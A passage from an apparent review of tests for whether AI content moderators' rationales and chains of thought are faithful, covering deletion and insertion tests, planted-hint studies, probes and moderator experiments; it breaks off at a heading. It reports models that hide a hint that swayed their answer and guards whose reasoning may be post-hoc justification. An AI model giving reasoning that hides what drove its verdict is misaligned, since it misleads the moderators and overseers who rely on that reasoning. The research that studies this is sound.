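On AEGIS2.0, the listed phrases accounted for most of the guard's confidence. On WildGuardMix, average confidence stayed above 0.5 even with all the listed phrases removed, so other parts of the prompt must often have mattered. Some WildGuardMix prompts try to disguise a harmful request, and the disguise itself might raise the guard's confidence.

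Islam and colleagues take the drops as evidence that the phrases are faithful. They did not delete random phrases for comparison or test the listed phrases alone, so it is unclear how much of each drop is due to the choice of words. A more basic problem is that removing "create a deadly poison" from a request for instructions leaves harmless text, which any competent guard should be less confident is unsafe. A person who had never seen the guard could have picked the same phrase and got the same drop, so when a verdict is accurate, a plausible rationale will often pass the test.

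Islam and colleagues tested only prompts that ARBITER had correctly flagged. False alarms would be more revealing, because the guard's reasons should differ from a person's in those cases.

The deletion test also covers only the list of phrases, not the written comparison above it. In a separate check of 200 prompts, two annotators found that the comparison conflicted with the final label about 15% of the time. The phrases may describe the basis of a verdict well even when the comparison does not.

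### Inserting a word

Deletion works only if a rationale quotes the post. To test free text that quotes nothing, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, added words to the input. Their test has three steps:

1. Insert a word into the input and run the model again.
2. Keep the cases in which the prediction changes.
3. Check whether the new explanation mentions the inserted word.

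Suppose that a classifier passes "Artists are parasites" but flags "Mexican artists are parasites" with the rationale "This post dehumanises artists." Adding "Mexican" changed the verdict, but the rationale doesn't mention it, so the rationale fails the test. It fails even though the new verdict is correct, since the policy protects national origin, and it fails whether the classifier produced the verdict or the rationale first.

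The test can reveal an omission but can't confirm that the rest of a rationale is true. Long rationales also pass more easily, because one that repeats the entire post always mentions the inserted word.

Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024) addressed this weakness in *The Probabilities Also Matter*. They kept all the insertions, including those that left the prediction unchanged, and measured how far each one shifted the model's probabilities. They then correlated the size of the shift with whether the explanation mentioned the inserted word. The correlation should be higher when explanations are more faithful, because faithful explanations mention the words that matter and omit the rest.

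For example, suppose four inserted words shift the hateful probability by 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. If the rationales mention only the first two words, the correlation between mentions and shifts is 0.94. If they mention only the first and third, it is 0.24. Rationales that mention all four get no credit, because the mentions don't vary and so can't correlate with the shifts.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues developed this approach further in the study of 75 models described earlier. One of their measures uses only whether the prediction changed, so it also works for commercial models whose probabilities are hidden. None of these word-insertion experiments focused on moderation.

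Inserting words usually leaves a readable sentence, which is an advantage over deleting them. But the result depends on which words the researchers try. A classifier's rationales might mention "Mexican" and "Muslim" when those words affect its decisions, but never mention that it also responds to a dialect.

### Whether altered posts are too strange

A common objection to deletion tests is that they give the classifier text unlike anything in its training. If the score falls when a post loses half of its words, the cause may be the broken sentence rather than the lost evidence. The same objection applies to sufficiency tests. Eilertsen and colleagues suggest that their classifier was more confident about the highlighted words alone because there was less distracting context, but the higher confidence could also come from the unusual input, such as a post reduced to a list of three insults.

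Masking can also mislead because some models may mistake the mask for a censored swear word. BERT's pretraining included masked words, so a mask is not entirely new to it, but Hu and Lee put the same kind of marker into posts for chatbots such as GPT-4o. "Immigrants are" followed by what looks like a censored word still reads like abuse, so the hateful probability could stay high even though the masked word was the reason for the verdict.

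Removing the words a rationale cites also damages the sentence, which can itself lower the classifier's score. One way to account for this is to remove the same number of random words instead and compare the two drops. The difference better measures the effect of the cited words themselves, though imperfectly, since losing a noun may damage a sentence more than losing an adverb.

Another approach is to train a model on incomplete posts so that fragments are familiar to it. Jethani and colleagues did this for EVAL-X, and Wiegreffe and colleagues did it when they hid important words. But this tests whether the words contain evidence that a newly trained model can use, and the classifier that a platform runs may have used different evidence.

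A third test replaces words with natural alternatives. Changing "Immigrants are parasites" to "Artists are parasites" produces an ordinary sentence and directly tests whether the protected group matters to the decision. But someone has to write suitable replacements, and each one tests only the difference between two words.

*Disagreeing Rationales* also uses a softer form of deletion, which weakens each word inside the network in proportion to its importance score instead of removing it. If removing and weakening words both measure faithfulness, they should rank classifiers similarly. Across about ten versions of the classifiers, the two forms of comprehensiveness had a correlation of 0.41 in English and 0.01 in Portuguese. For sufficiency, the correlations were −0.46 and −0.21, so versions that did better on one form tended to do worse on the other.

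These correlations are imprecise because there are so few versions, but the choice of measure can also change which method looks better. On English posts, Eilertsen and colleagues' original method had better sufficiency than the fill-in method when the researchers removed words (−0.013 against 0.067), but worse sufficiency when they weakened them (0.283 against 0.145). Anyone who claims that one classifier's highlights are "more faithful" therefore needs to specify the test.

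The same researchers report a strong negative correlation between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are both good, so the two measures tend to favour the same classifiers. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, which looks like a misreading. The disagreement is between different ways of removing words.

### Keeping the post and changing the rule

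None of these tests shows whether a classifier applies the rule its rationale cites. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, kept each text the same and gave the model one of three rules, which they call criteria. If two criteria require different verdicts on the same text, a model that applies them should change its verdict.

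Existing datasets don't have a separate label for each criterion, so the researchers made their own with a method called DECO. A language model, GPT-4.1, gave each text six scores from 0 to 10 without being told the criteria. The scores cover sensitive wording, harmful themes, the author's approval, step-by-step instructions, vivid detail and the author's distance from the subject. Fixed rules then turned the scores into labels:

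| Criterion | What makes a text unsafe | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | explicit, severe or dominant sensitive wording | wording above 2 |
| Intention | the author endorses or encourages harm | theme above 3, approval above 3, and approval more than 2 points above distance |
| Demonstration | practical guidance or details to imitate | theme above 3, and either instructions or vivid detail above 4 |

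The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?", for example, is unsafe under the intention criterion but safe under the demonstration criterion, because it asks for instructions without containing any. Llama-3.1-70B classified it as unsafe under both criteria.

Zhang and colleagues tested four models on four datasets. The next table covers only the texts on which intention and demonstration require different verdicts, and gives the share for which a model got both right:

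| Model | Civil Comments | X-Sensitive | OpenAI Moderation | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

A model that ignored the criterion would give the same answer twice and score zero. One that answered at random would score about 0.25. Newer models have replaced these four, but two of the four were among the strongest available not long before, and all were at least 90% accurate on ToxicChat's original labels.

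The models did respond to some changes in the criterion. When the appearance and demonstration criteria required different verdicts on a text, GPT-5.2 got both right 58% to 86% of the time, depending on the dataset. The models had the most trouble distinguishing what an author wants from what a text enables.

Overall accuracy can hide this difficulty. On Civil Comments, Gemini was 92% accurate for intention and 99% accurate for demonstration. But few of the comments were unsafe under either criterion, and Gemini found only 25% of those unsafe for intention and 50% of those unsafe for demonstration.

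Zhang and colleagues collected verdicts, not rationales, so their results don't directly measure faithfulness. But they weaken the case for taking a cited criterion at face value. Suppose a model flags the question about killing and writes, "This text provides instructions for violence." If it also flags the question under a rule about intention, the supposed instructions probably didn't produce the verdict. A general impression of danger would better explain both verdicts, and the model could then cite whichever criterion it was given.

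The model may also have applied the criterion but misunderstood it, like the imagined classifier that counts artists as a protected group. In another example, someone asks which piracy websites to avoid. Llama correctly called this safe under the intention criterion but unsafe under the demonstration criterion. The change of criterion changed its verdict, but in the wrong direction. Asking for a rationale under each criterion would help separate these cases. If the verdict stayed the same while the stated reason switched from intention to instructions, the reason would look like a post-hoc justification.

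#### How far to trust the model-made labels

The low scores could partly reflect errors in the DECO labels. GPT-4.1 was not given the criteria, so it couldn't have chosen a verdict under one of them and then adjusted the scores to fit. But a general impression that a text is harmful could still have raised several scores at once.

Five people with experience in language research checked 200 texts. Their majority decision matched the DECO label 82% of the time for appearance, 84% for intention and 98% for demonstration. On average, individual annotators agreed with DECO more often than with one another, but the two figures are not comparable because the researchers treated "uncertain" answers differently in each. They counted a disagreement between annotators when one answered "uncertain" and another gave a verdict, but left uncertain answers out of the comparison with DECO.

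Labeling errors matter more on texts where two criteria conflict, because a single wrong label can create a conflict. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 comments are truly unsafe for intention and none are for demonstration. If the labels identify all 100 but also wrongly mark 10% of the other 900 as unsafe for intention, 90 of the 190 apparent conflicts will be false, and a perfect model would score only 0.53. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues included extra conflicting texts in the human check, especially for intention and demonstration. Agreement there was high, so wrong labels alone are unlikely to explain scores as low as 0.06.

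One of the fixed rules may also be unfair to the models. GPT-4.1 scored vivid detail by how sensory or concrete a description was, and a high score is enough to make a text with a harmful theme unsafe for demonstration. But the models were instructed to treat general descriptions of harm as safe unless they included guidance or details someone could imitate. The rule could therefore label a graphic news report of a stabbing "unsafe" and mark a model wrong for following its instructions. The 98% agreement on demonstration suggests that such cases were rare in the small sample of 200 texts that people checked, but they may be more common in ToxicChat, where the scores were lowest.

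## Tests that interfere with the written reasoning or read the model's internal state

When a researcher changes the post or the policy, a reasoning guard writes new reasoning as well as a new verdict, so a changed verdict does not show whether the guard used what it wrote. To find out, the researcher can keep the post fixed and change the chain of thought, or check the network's internal state for signs of a verdict before the reasoning begins. Most of these methods come from work on exam-style questions, and researchers have applied few of them to content moderation.

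### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, proposed four interventions that researchers still use. Suppose a guard flags "Immigrants are parasites" after writing that the post targets immigrants, that immigration status is a protected characteristic, and that the post compares the group to parasites. A researcher could then:

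- cut the chain after the first sentence and ask for the verdict at once
- insert an error, such as "immigration status is not protected", and let the guard continue from there
- reword the start of the chain without changing its meaning, and let the guard continue
- replace the whole chain with dots

If cutting or corrupting the written reasoning never changes the answer, the model probably isn't using it. Rewording the reasoning tests whether its phrasing carries hidden information, and replacing it with dots tests whether the model merely benefits from more computation before it answers.

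Lanham and colleagues ran these tests on a 175-billion-parameter chat model with eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The last two columns below give, roughly, the share of answers that differed from the original, averaged over the points at which they cut the chain or inserted the error:

| Questions | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain | Changed by cutting | Changed by an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
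| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Dots did not improve accuracy and rewording barely changed it, so the chain's benefit seems to have come from its content. The model's reliance on that content varied widely. On the logic questions, the chain raised accuracy by only one point, but cutting it changed more answers than on any other set except algebra, so the chain must have spoiled nearly as many answers as it corrected. A small gain in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model ignores its reasoning.

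An unchanged answer can also mislead. After the researchers insert an error, the model writes the rest of the chain itself and may correct the mistake, in which case the answer stays the same because of the reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues found that larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. Siegel, Heess and colleagues later found the opposite for explanations. Both results could be true, because a more capable model may rely less on its written reasoning and still describe its decision better.

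### Planting a hint

Another test gives the model a reason for its answer that its training might discourage it from disclosing. Researchers ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer and check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. For a moderation guard, the hint could be a note that a senior moderator thinks the post is fine.

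Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that models could write convincing arguments for answers that a planted bias had caused. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) report in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* that those models revealed their use of a planted hint in less than 20% of samples.

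Researchers now dispute what such an omission proves. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, first reproduced the pessimistic result with three small models and three kinds of hint. In every combination, at least 80% of the chains left out a hint that had changed the answer. They then replaced those chains with dots. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, and in one setting 60%, so chains that left out the hint still affected the answer. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many of these chains were incomplete rather than unfaithful.

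They also had the models write many chains for each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it reached about 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B but stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. When the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares, extra chains hardly raised this chance.

The figure of 0.9 offers limited reassurance because a moderator normally reads only one chain. If every chain had the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 did would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. If a guard cleared a post because of the senior moderator's note, a chain that discussed only the post would mislead the person who reported the post, even if every sentence in the chain had some influence on the decision.

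Zaman and Srivastava separated a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written reasoning. Their most useful finding for moderation is that a hint can influence the answer partly through the reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentions it.

### Making a model unlearn a step

Tutek and colleagues (2025) change the model instead of the text. According to Zaman and Srivastava, Tutek's team trains the model to unlearn a single reasoning step, with a penalty that keeps the rest of its behaviour close to the original. They then ask the question again without a chain of thought. If the answer changes, they count the step as faithful, and they count the whole chain as faithful if it has at least one such step.

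In the immigrants example, this test would make the guard unlearn that immigration status is a protected characteristic. If the guard then stopped flagging the post, that knowledge had contributed to the original verdict. Unlike the tests that edit the written reasoning, this one can count a rationale as accurate even if the guard wrote it after deciding, because it checks whether the guard relies on the stated fact at all.

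Zaman and Srivastava applied the method to chains that had failed the hint test. On every question set and with every hint, at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B chains they could evaluate contained a faithful step. Gemma-3-4B showed the reverse pattern, doing better when they replaced the chain with dots and worse when they made it unlearn steps. The two tests evidently measure different things.

The unlearning test works only where the model gives the same answer with and without its chain. Longer chains also have more chances to pass, since unlearning only one step has to change the answer. Unlearning a step may also damage related knowledge despite the penalty, so the loss of that step may not be the only cause of a changed answer.

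### Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from a network's internal activity, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. Cox and colleagues recorded this activity just before a model began its chain. They averaged it over questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

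w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The probe predicts "yes" more strongly when the activity for a new question points more closely in the direction w. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

The researchers tested five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. They also took 50 correct answers per model and task, and replaced each chain either with dots or with a slightly edited version that implied the wrong answer. The ranges cover the five models:

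| Question | Probe quality before the chain | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by a wrong chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the sentence contain an anachronism? | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Does the conclusion follow? | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Is the action appropriate? | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Is the sports sentence plausible? | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |

Of these tasks, judging whether an action such as "telling on people" is appropriate is the closest to moderation. The probe predicted the answer almost perfectly before the model had written any reasoning, and the models hardly ever needed the reasoning chain to reach it. Yet a wrong chain still changed 10% to 38% of the answers. A model can have an answer before it reasons and still change it when the reasoning supports a different one, so finding an early verdict in a guard model would not show that its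 reasoning has no effect.

To test whether the early signal influences the answer, Cox and colleagues added w to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model wrote. This changed answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size. Sometimes the model invented a fact that fit the new answer, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other times it stated true premises and then drew the opposite conclusion. However, the researchers kept adding or subtracting w until the model had answered, so this may have partly changed the answer directly.

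For GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason before answering, probes were much less accurate on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, anachronisms, the probe still scored above 0.9, but pushing the model's internal activity in the probe's direction changed hardly any answers. This suggests that the signal predicted the answer without controlling it.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' outputs, reports that editing a judge's internal activity could flip its verdict at layers earlier than the first one where a probe could detect the verdict. A probe's failure to detect a verdict therefore doesn't prove that the model is still undecided.

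### LeanGuard and the claim that guards decide first

*GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained guards on about 127,000 examples with 460,000 written reasoning steps. The largest guard beat LLaMA Guard 3 by 20.84% in average F1. But the two guards differ in much more than reasoning, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the reasoning contributed.

Na isolated the reasoning in the 2026 paper that introduced LeanGuard, a small guard that returns labels without any. Using GuardReasoner's data, Na trained the same language model once to write reasoning before its verdict and once to give the verdict alone. The scores are average F1 across three tasks (detecting harmful prompts, harmful replies and refusals), and each is the mean of three training runs:

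| Model | With reasoning | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| LeanGuard | – | 82.90 |

For Llama, the difference is negligible. Na puts less weight on the seven-point gap for T5, which may reflect a weakness in how that model generates long outputs. LeanGuard, which has 395 million parameters and reads each input once, needs about a hundredth of the reasoning guard's computation. Na also extends the conclusion to models with 3 billion parameters, but that evidence compares GuardReasoner with LeanGuard, which have different architectures, so the controlled evidence covers only the smaller models.

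Islam and colleagues ran a similar comparison on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model while developing ARBITER. With ordinary training, adding a simple chain of thought lowered F1 on all three datasets, including a drop from 81.25 to 52.61 on ToxicChat. When they gave the label more weight in training, the guard with simple reasoning scored 83.31. They did not report results for a guard trained with the new weighting but without reasoning, so the weighting may explain the higher score.

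Na goes further and argues that the reasoning guard's chain is a post-hoc justification, written after the guard has reached its verdict. Na supports this with an argument about information, an experiment with resampled chains, and a probe.

#### What the information argument leaves open

Let X be the post, R the chain and Y the correct label. The guard generates R from X, so anyone who already knows X learns nothing more about Y by reading R. In the notation of information theory:

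I(Y; R | X) = 0

This is also true of useful reasoning. The written working for 17 × 24 contains no information beyond the two numbers, but most people need it to get the answer. Na accepts this and relies on the experiments to show that the chain doesn't help with the computation either.

The formula also concerns the correct label, not the guard's verdict, V. The guard computes V from both the post and the chain, and two chains for one post may lead to different verdicts, so I(V; R | X) can be greater than zero. The equation above holds whether the guard ignores its chain or follows it every time.

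Written reasoning can change moderation verdicts. *SoftHateBench* (2026) tested three small general-purpose models on posts that imply a hostile conclusion without stating it. The models missed many of these posts but detected far more when the researchers supplied the unstated premise and the principle connecting it to the conclusion. Those steps came from outside the model and all pointed towards hostility, so they may have given the answer away. Still, the results show that a model can fail to make an inference from the post alone and succeed when given the intermediate steps.

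#### Why a stable verdict is not a fixed one

In the resampling experiment, Na had the guard write several new chains of reasoning for each input and took the majority verdict, which differed from the original on only 5.08% of inputs. Na infers that the guard had effectively decided before reasoning. The argument assumes that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the final verdict matches the first verdict, meaning the one the guard would give from the post alone. The chain can then correct a wrong first verdict with probability at most ε, which Na takes to be about 5%.

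The algebra is sound, but the experiment doesn't measure ε, because the guard writes a chain before every verdict and never gives one without it. A majority vote does estimate the guard's most likely verdict across all the chains it could write, but if that were defined as the first verdict, the chains would have helped to produce it.

Reliable reasoning would also give stable verdicts. Suppose a guard has no early verdict, and each chain of reasoning independently leads to the usual verdict with probability 0.95. A majority of five chains would then give the usual verdict 99.9% of the time, and a single verdict would differ from that majority about 5.1% of the time. With these invented numbers, a guard that decides entirely by reasoning would produce almost exactly Na's result.

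Equal accuracy also doesn't show whether a guard's verdicts depend on its reasoning. On Lanham and colleagues' logic questions, the model depended on its chain of thought but gained almost no accuracy from it. Na's two Llama guards were also trained separately, so one may have learned to reach verdicts through its reasoning while the other learned to reach them directly, just as accurately.

#### What the probe detected

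Na also recorded the reasoning guard's internal state near the start, middle and end of the chain. A probe fitted to the state at the verdict gave a probability of about 0.67 for "harmful", both at the verdict and near the start of the chain. Na concludes that the guard had fixed its verdict before writing the chain.

The early reading came from a token inside the chain, so the guard may already have written something relevant. More importantly, a signal of harm isn't necessarily a decision. A request about poison and a question about the best hacker movies both contain alarming words, and a probe could detect the guard's internal response to those words before the guard has determined whether the request is dangerous. Cox and colleagues' result for GPT-OSS 20B shows that even an accurate early signal may have little effect on the answer.

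Another of Na's findings makes the flat 0.67 harder to interpret. When Na set the threshold to flag only 1% of harmless inputs, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful ones and the reasoning guard caught only 10.1%. Na attributes the difference to the reasoning guard's confidence, which tends towards 0 or 1. If its confidence is usually that extreme, a probe reading of 0.67 at the verdict can't be its confidence in a typical case. If 0.67 is instead an average over many inputs, it could stay flat while individual readings rose and fell.

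Na's results make a good case for using a guard that needs less compute on current benchmarks, though Na suggests these may be too easy for reasoning to help. A single number computed from LeanGuard's internal state already separates harmful from harmless inputs, with a score of 0.926 on the same scale as Cox and colleagues' probes. Na expects reasoning to help more with policies that take several steps to apply. The rule against dehumanisation, which has three required elements and an exception for counter speech, would be a fairer test of whether reasoning helps.

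### The experiment that would decide the matter

In the process that Na describes, an early verdict could still work through the chain. To detect this, an experiment has to change the early state and the chain separately. For a post that the guard correctly flags, it could go as follows:

1. Replace the chain with dots and ask for the verdict. This gives the first verdict that Na's argument requires.
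2. Edit the guard's own chain as little as possible so that it implies "safe", remove any statement of the verdict, and ask for the verdict on the original post. For comparison, make equally small edits that don't change what the chain implies.
3. Push the guard's internal state towards "safe" while it writes a new chain, and stop before it gives the verdict.
4. Give the new chain to an unaltered copy of the guard, along with the original post.

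If the verdict stays "unsafe" in step 2, the guard is relying on the direct route from post to verdict. If it changes to "safe" much more often than after the comparison edits, the guard is using the content of its chain. Steps 3 and 4 test whether an early verdict shapes that content. If the push leads the guard to write a chain supporting "safe", and the unaltered copy then returns "safe" when given that chain, the early state affects the verdict through the chain, which would make the chain both a cause of the verdict and a rationalisation.

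Nobody appears to have published even step 2 for a safety guard's written reasoning. In July 2026, Islam and colleagues observed that reasoning guards generally come without an analysis of faithfulness. In the closest experiment, they swapped internal states in LR-Guard, but that guard writes no reasoning before its verdict.

ARBITER's written comparison sometimes conflicts with its final label. Between the two, the guard names a winner, "safe" or "unsafe", which matched the label in 99.5% of prompts. Nearly all the conflicts therefore arise when the guard names the winner, and something other than the comparison's stated conclusion determines that choice. Wang and colleagues argue that a guard's verdict should enforce its own rationale, and step 2 would directly test whether it does. The test would also be easy to run, since Na has released the models and code.

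### Whether models stand by their reasons

Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Aligned Faithfulness in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, question a model about its reasons instead of editing them. Their method has three stages:

1. The model says whether a text is toxic and lists its reasons.
2. In a new conversation, the model sees the text and the list, and says whether the verdict needs any further reasons.
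3. In more new conversations, the model considers the reasons individually. If it called the text toxic, it sees one reason at a time and says whether that reason is enough. If it called the text non-toxic, it sees the list with one reason missing and says whether the list needs more.

The researchers compare the responses with those of an ideally rational person, a standard they take from the philosophical study of everyday argument. Such a person would give relevant reasons without repetition and would not need to add to them later. This person would treat each reason for "toxic" as sufficient on its own and each reason for "non-toxic" as necessary.

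Six scores measure how close a model comes. The score for the sufficiency of a single reason is:

score = w × C × (1 − I)

C is the model's confidence in its response, calculated from the probabilities of its words. I is higher when the model confidently adds reasons that differ from its original ones. The weight w is 1 if the model rates its original reason sufficient, 0.5 if it is unsure and 0.1 if it rates the reason insufficient. With C = 0.9 and I = 0.5, the score is 0.45 for a rating of sufficient and 0.045 for a rating of insufficient.

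Mothilal and colleagues tested four models, all now old, on 1,024 texts from each of five datasets. Llama-70B reaffirmed its full list of reasons 89% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset and the question. Llama-8B often called its list sufficient but then added more reasons. Ministral-8B called its list sufficient only three times in the study.

The models did worse on individual reasons. Llama-70B's sufficiency scores were between 0.06 and 0.14, compared with an average of 0.36 for Llama-8B. Ministral-8B had the highest necessity scores, but mainly because it requested more reasons regardless of its verdict. Some low scores may have arisen because models misinterpreted the question, since Ministral-8B and the smallest Llama model often just repeated that the text was toxic. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent benchmark for checking the scores.

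This notion of faithfulness differs from the causal one that Jacovi and Goldberg defined. Mothilal and colleagues ask whether a model argues as an ideal person would, and they explicitly separate this from whether its reasons describe how it reached the verdict. The imagined classifier that flags any post containing "parasites" could score well if its text generator consistently defended the sentence about protected groups. It could score badly if it accurately reported that the word triggered the flag, because a rational person would want a better reason.

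The standard for individual reasons also fits some policies poorly. It assumes that one unsafe feature makes a text toxic, which works if each reason describes a complete violation. But a post violates the rule against dehumanisation only if it contains all three required elements, so one missing element is enough to show that a post complies. A model that correctly said "the post targets immigrants" was not sufficient grounds for removal would lose points.

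## Studies of moderators and users who read rationales

Moderators often have less than 20 seconds to review a post. Researchers have measured whether rationales make moderators faster, more accurate or easier to mislead, though most participants were crowdworkers. Most of the rationales came from human annotators, the researchers or a language model that had been told which verdict to defend. The results show how useful or persuasive a rationale is, but not whether it describes what produced the verdict.

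### Rationales that point to the right words

The best evidence on professionals is a 2024 experiment by Calabrese and colleagues with 25 moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts from PLEAD, 800 in each of three settings: the post alone, the post with the text of the rule it allegedly broke (a generic rationale), and the post with the words that fill each slot marked (a structured rationale). For "Immigrants are parasites", the generic rationale describes dehumanising speech in general, without mentioning the post's own words.

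| Compared with the post alone | Generic | Structured |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in time per post | +0.02 s | −1.34 s |
| Moderators who became significantly faster | 20% | 36% |
| Moderators who became significantly slower | 28% | 12% |
| Moderators who said they used it consistently | 8% | 60% |

The structured rationales reduced the average time moderators spent on each post by 7.4%, from 18.14 seconds. The three moderators who were slower with the rationales all saw that setting first, so they may still have been getting used to the posts.

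Neither kind of rationale significantly changed accuracy, even though a fifth of the posts came with a wrong one. In half of those cases the post was hateful and only the reason was wrong, so a moderator who accepted the rationale without thinking would still reach the right verdict. Only the other half, 80 posts per setting, could lead a moderator to the wrong verdict. With 25 moderators, those posts still produced about 2,000 judgements, so the result is fair evidence that experienced moderators can resist a wrong rationale.

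The researchers took the correct rationales from PLEAD's human annotations and edited others to make them wrong. They did not use rationales from a classifier because the best available model made too many errors to test what correct rationales can do. The time saved therefore shows the value of a specific and mostly correct rationale, whatever its origin.

Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025), in *Hate Explained*, added a useful control. They had 100 crowdworkers judge about 63 posts each and compared real highlights with random ones. Some highlights marked words that express an intent, such as a threat or an insult, and others marked mentions of social groups:

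| What the crowdworkers saw | Accuracy | Seconds per post |
|---|---|---|
| Post alone | 67% | 27.0 |
| Intent highlighted | 79% | 33.3 |
| Random "intent" highlights | 66% | 38.3 |
| Group highlighted | 68% | 34.1 |
| Random "group" highlights | 64% | 39.5 |
| Classifier's confidence | 71% | 31.8 |
| Random confidence | 67% | 33.7 |

Random highlights did not help, so the gain from the intent highlights came from the words they marked. The crowdworkers became slower but more accurate, while the Snapchat moderators became faster with no gain in accuracy. One likely reason is that the professionals already knew how to apply a policy and mainly needed to find the relevant words. Researchers still understand little about what affects the quality of joint human-AI decisions. *Factors That Matter* (Mahlow, 2026), a review prompted by this gap, identifies 14 factors that influence meaningful human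 involvement in moderation.

The random confidence scores are the closest thing to a rationale whose faithfulness is known, because they had no connection to the classifier. Participants who saw them rated the model's certainty at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.08 for those who saw the real scores. Carvallo and colleagues suggest that people could not tell the two apart. But the averages could be this close even if people noticed differences on individual posts, and accuracy was slightly higher with the real scores.

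### Helpful text that does not explain the verdict

Highlights are less helpful when a post's prejudice is implied. In *BiasX* (2023), 454 crowdworkers judged 30 posts: 10 easy ones, 10 with subtle prejudice, and 10 harmless ones that looked toxic. Each worker saw either no explanations, only the name of the targeted group, explanations by GPT-3.5, or explanations written by the researchers.

The researchers' explanations raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on the subtly toxic posts and 7.7 points on the deceptively harmless ones. GPT-3.5's explanations raised accuracy by only 2.4 points on the subtly toxic posts, where only 60% of the explanations were correct. One correct explanation, about a stereotype of transgender people, raised the share of right answers from about 40% to 60%. Another explanation wrongly described a prejudiced post as harmless, and only 39.8% of its readers judged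 the post correctly, compared with 55.4% of people who saw no explanation.

The researchers found the 20 hard posts by looking for ones that a toxicity classifier got wrong. A faithful explanation of its verdict would have described how it reached the wrong label. The explanations that helped people most argued for the opposite label, so they could not have explained the classifier's verdict.

*ComplLLM* (2026) trains a language model to pick out facts that an earlier verdict seems to have missed. In a test, 232 people saw the verdict of one demographic group of annotators, then judged whether conversations with chatbots were toxic. The correct answer was the majority view of all annotators. Participants were right 49.8% of the time with the earlier verdict alone, 60.9% with the added facts, and 48.2% with a strong model's prediction instead of the facts. The most useful text was again about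 the content.

### When the verdict is wrong

The strongest recent evidence on errors comes from people who report posts. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, analysed the reports of 450 people in Germany who looked through a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal. For each illegal post, participants had to choose the provision of German law that it violated. One group had no AI help, another saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. In the two groups with help, the AI favoured the right provision for one illegal post and a wrong one for the other:

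| Share who chose the right provision | One suggestion with a rationale | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| AI wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |

When the AI was wrong, the arguments for and against gave stronger support to the wrong provision, yet most people still chose correctly. The arguments helped most when the wrong provision was close to the right one, such as incitement to crime instead of incitement to hatred. These plausible mistakes also did the most damage overall.

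The 4.7-point difference when the AI was right could be due to chance. Taken at face value, the figures imply that the single suggestion leads to more correct reports only if the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. The single suggestion was also quicker when the AI was right, with a median of 204 seconds against 236.

Sekwenz and colleagues had no group that saw the suggestion without a rationale. People might have followed a bare suggestion just as often, so the 46% does not show how much harm the rationale did. Neither kind of help reliably changed the quality of the reasons participants wrote in their own reports, although the researchers warn in the abstract that a single suggestion can make those reasons worse.

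Studies outside moderation that included such a comparison had conflicting results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw a wrong answer from a language model were right 21.8% of the time with the answer alone, 17.2% with an explanation, and 31.8% with links to sources instead. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, an admission test for American law schools. They were right 72.5% of the time with a language model's explanations, compared with 48.5% with only its predictions. With explanations, they also overcame 47.5% of its wrong predictions, more than with any other kind of help. The results may differ because a reader can check an LSAT argument against the text of the question. A moderator can likewise check a claim about a post's words against the post, but not a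 claim about what an unfamiliar phrase means in some online community.

#### Arguments for either side

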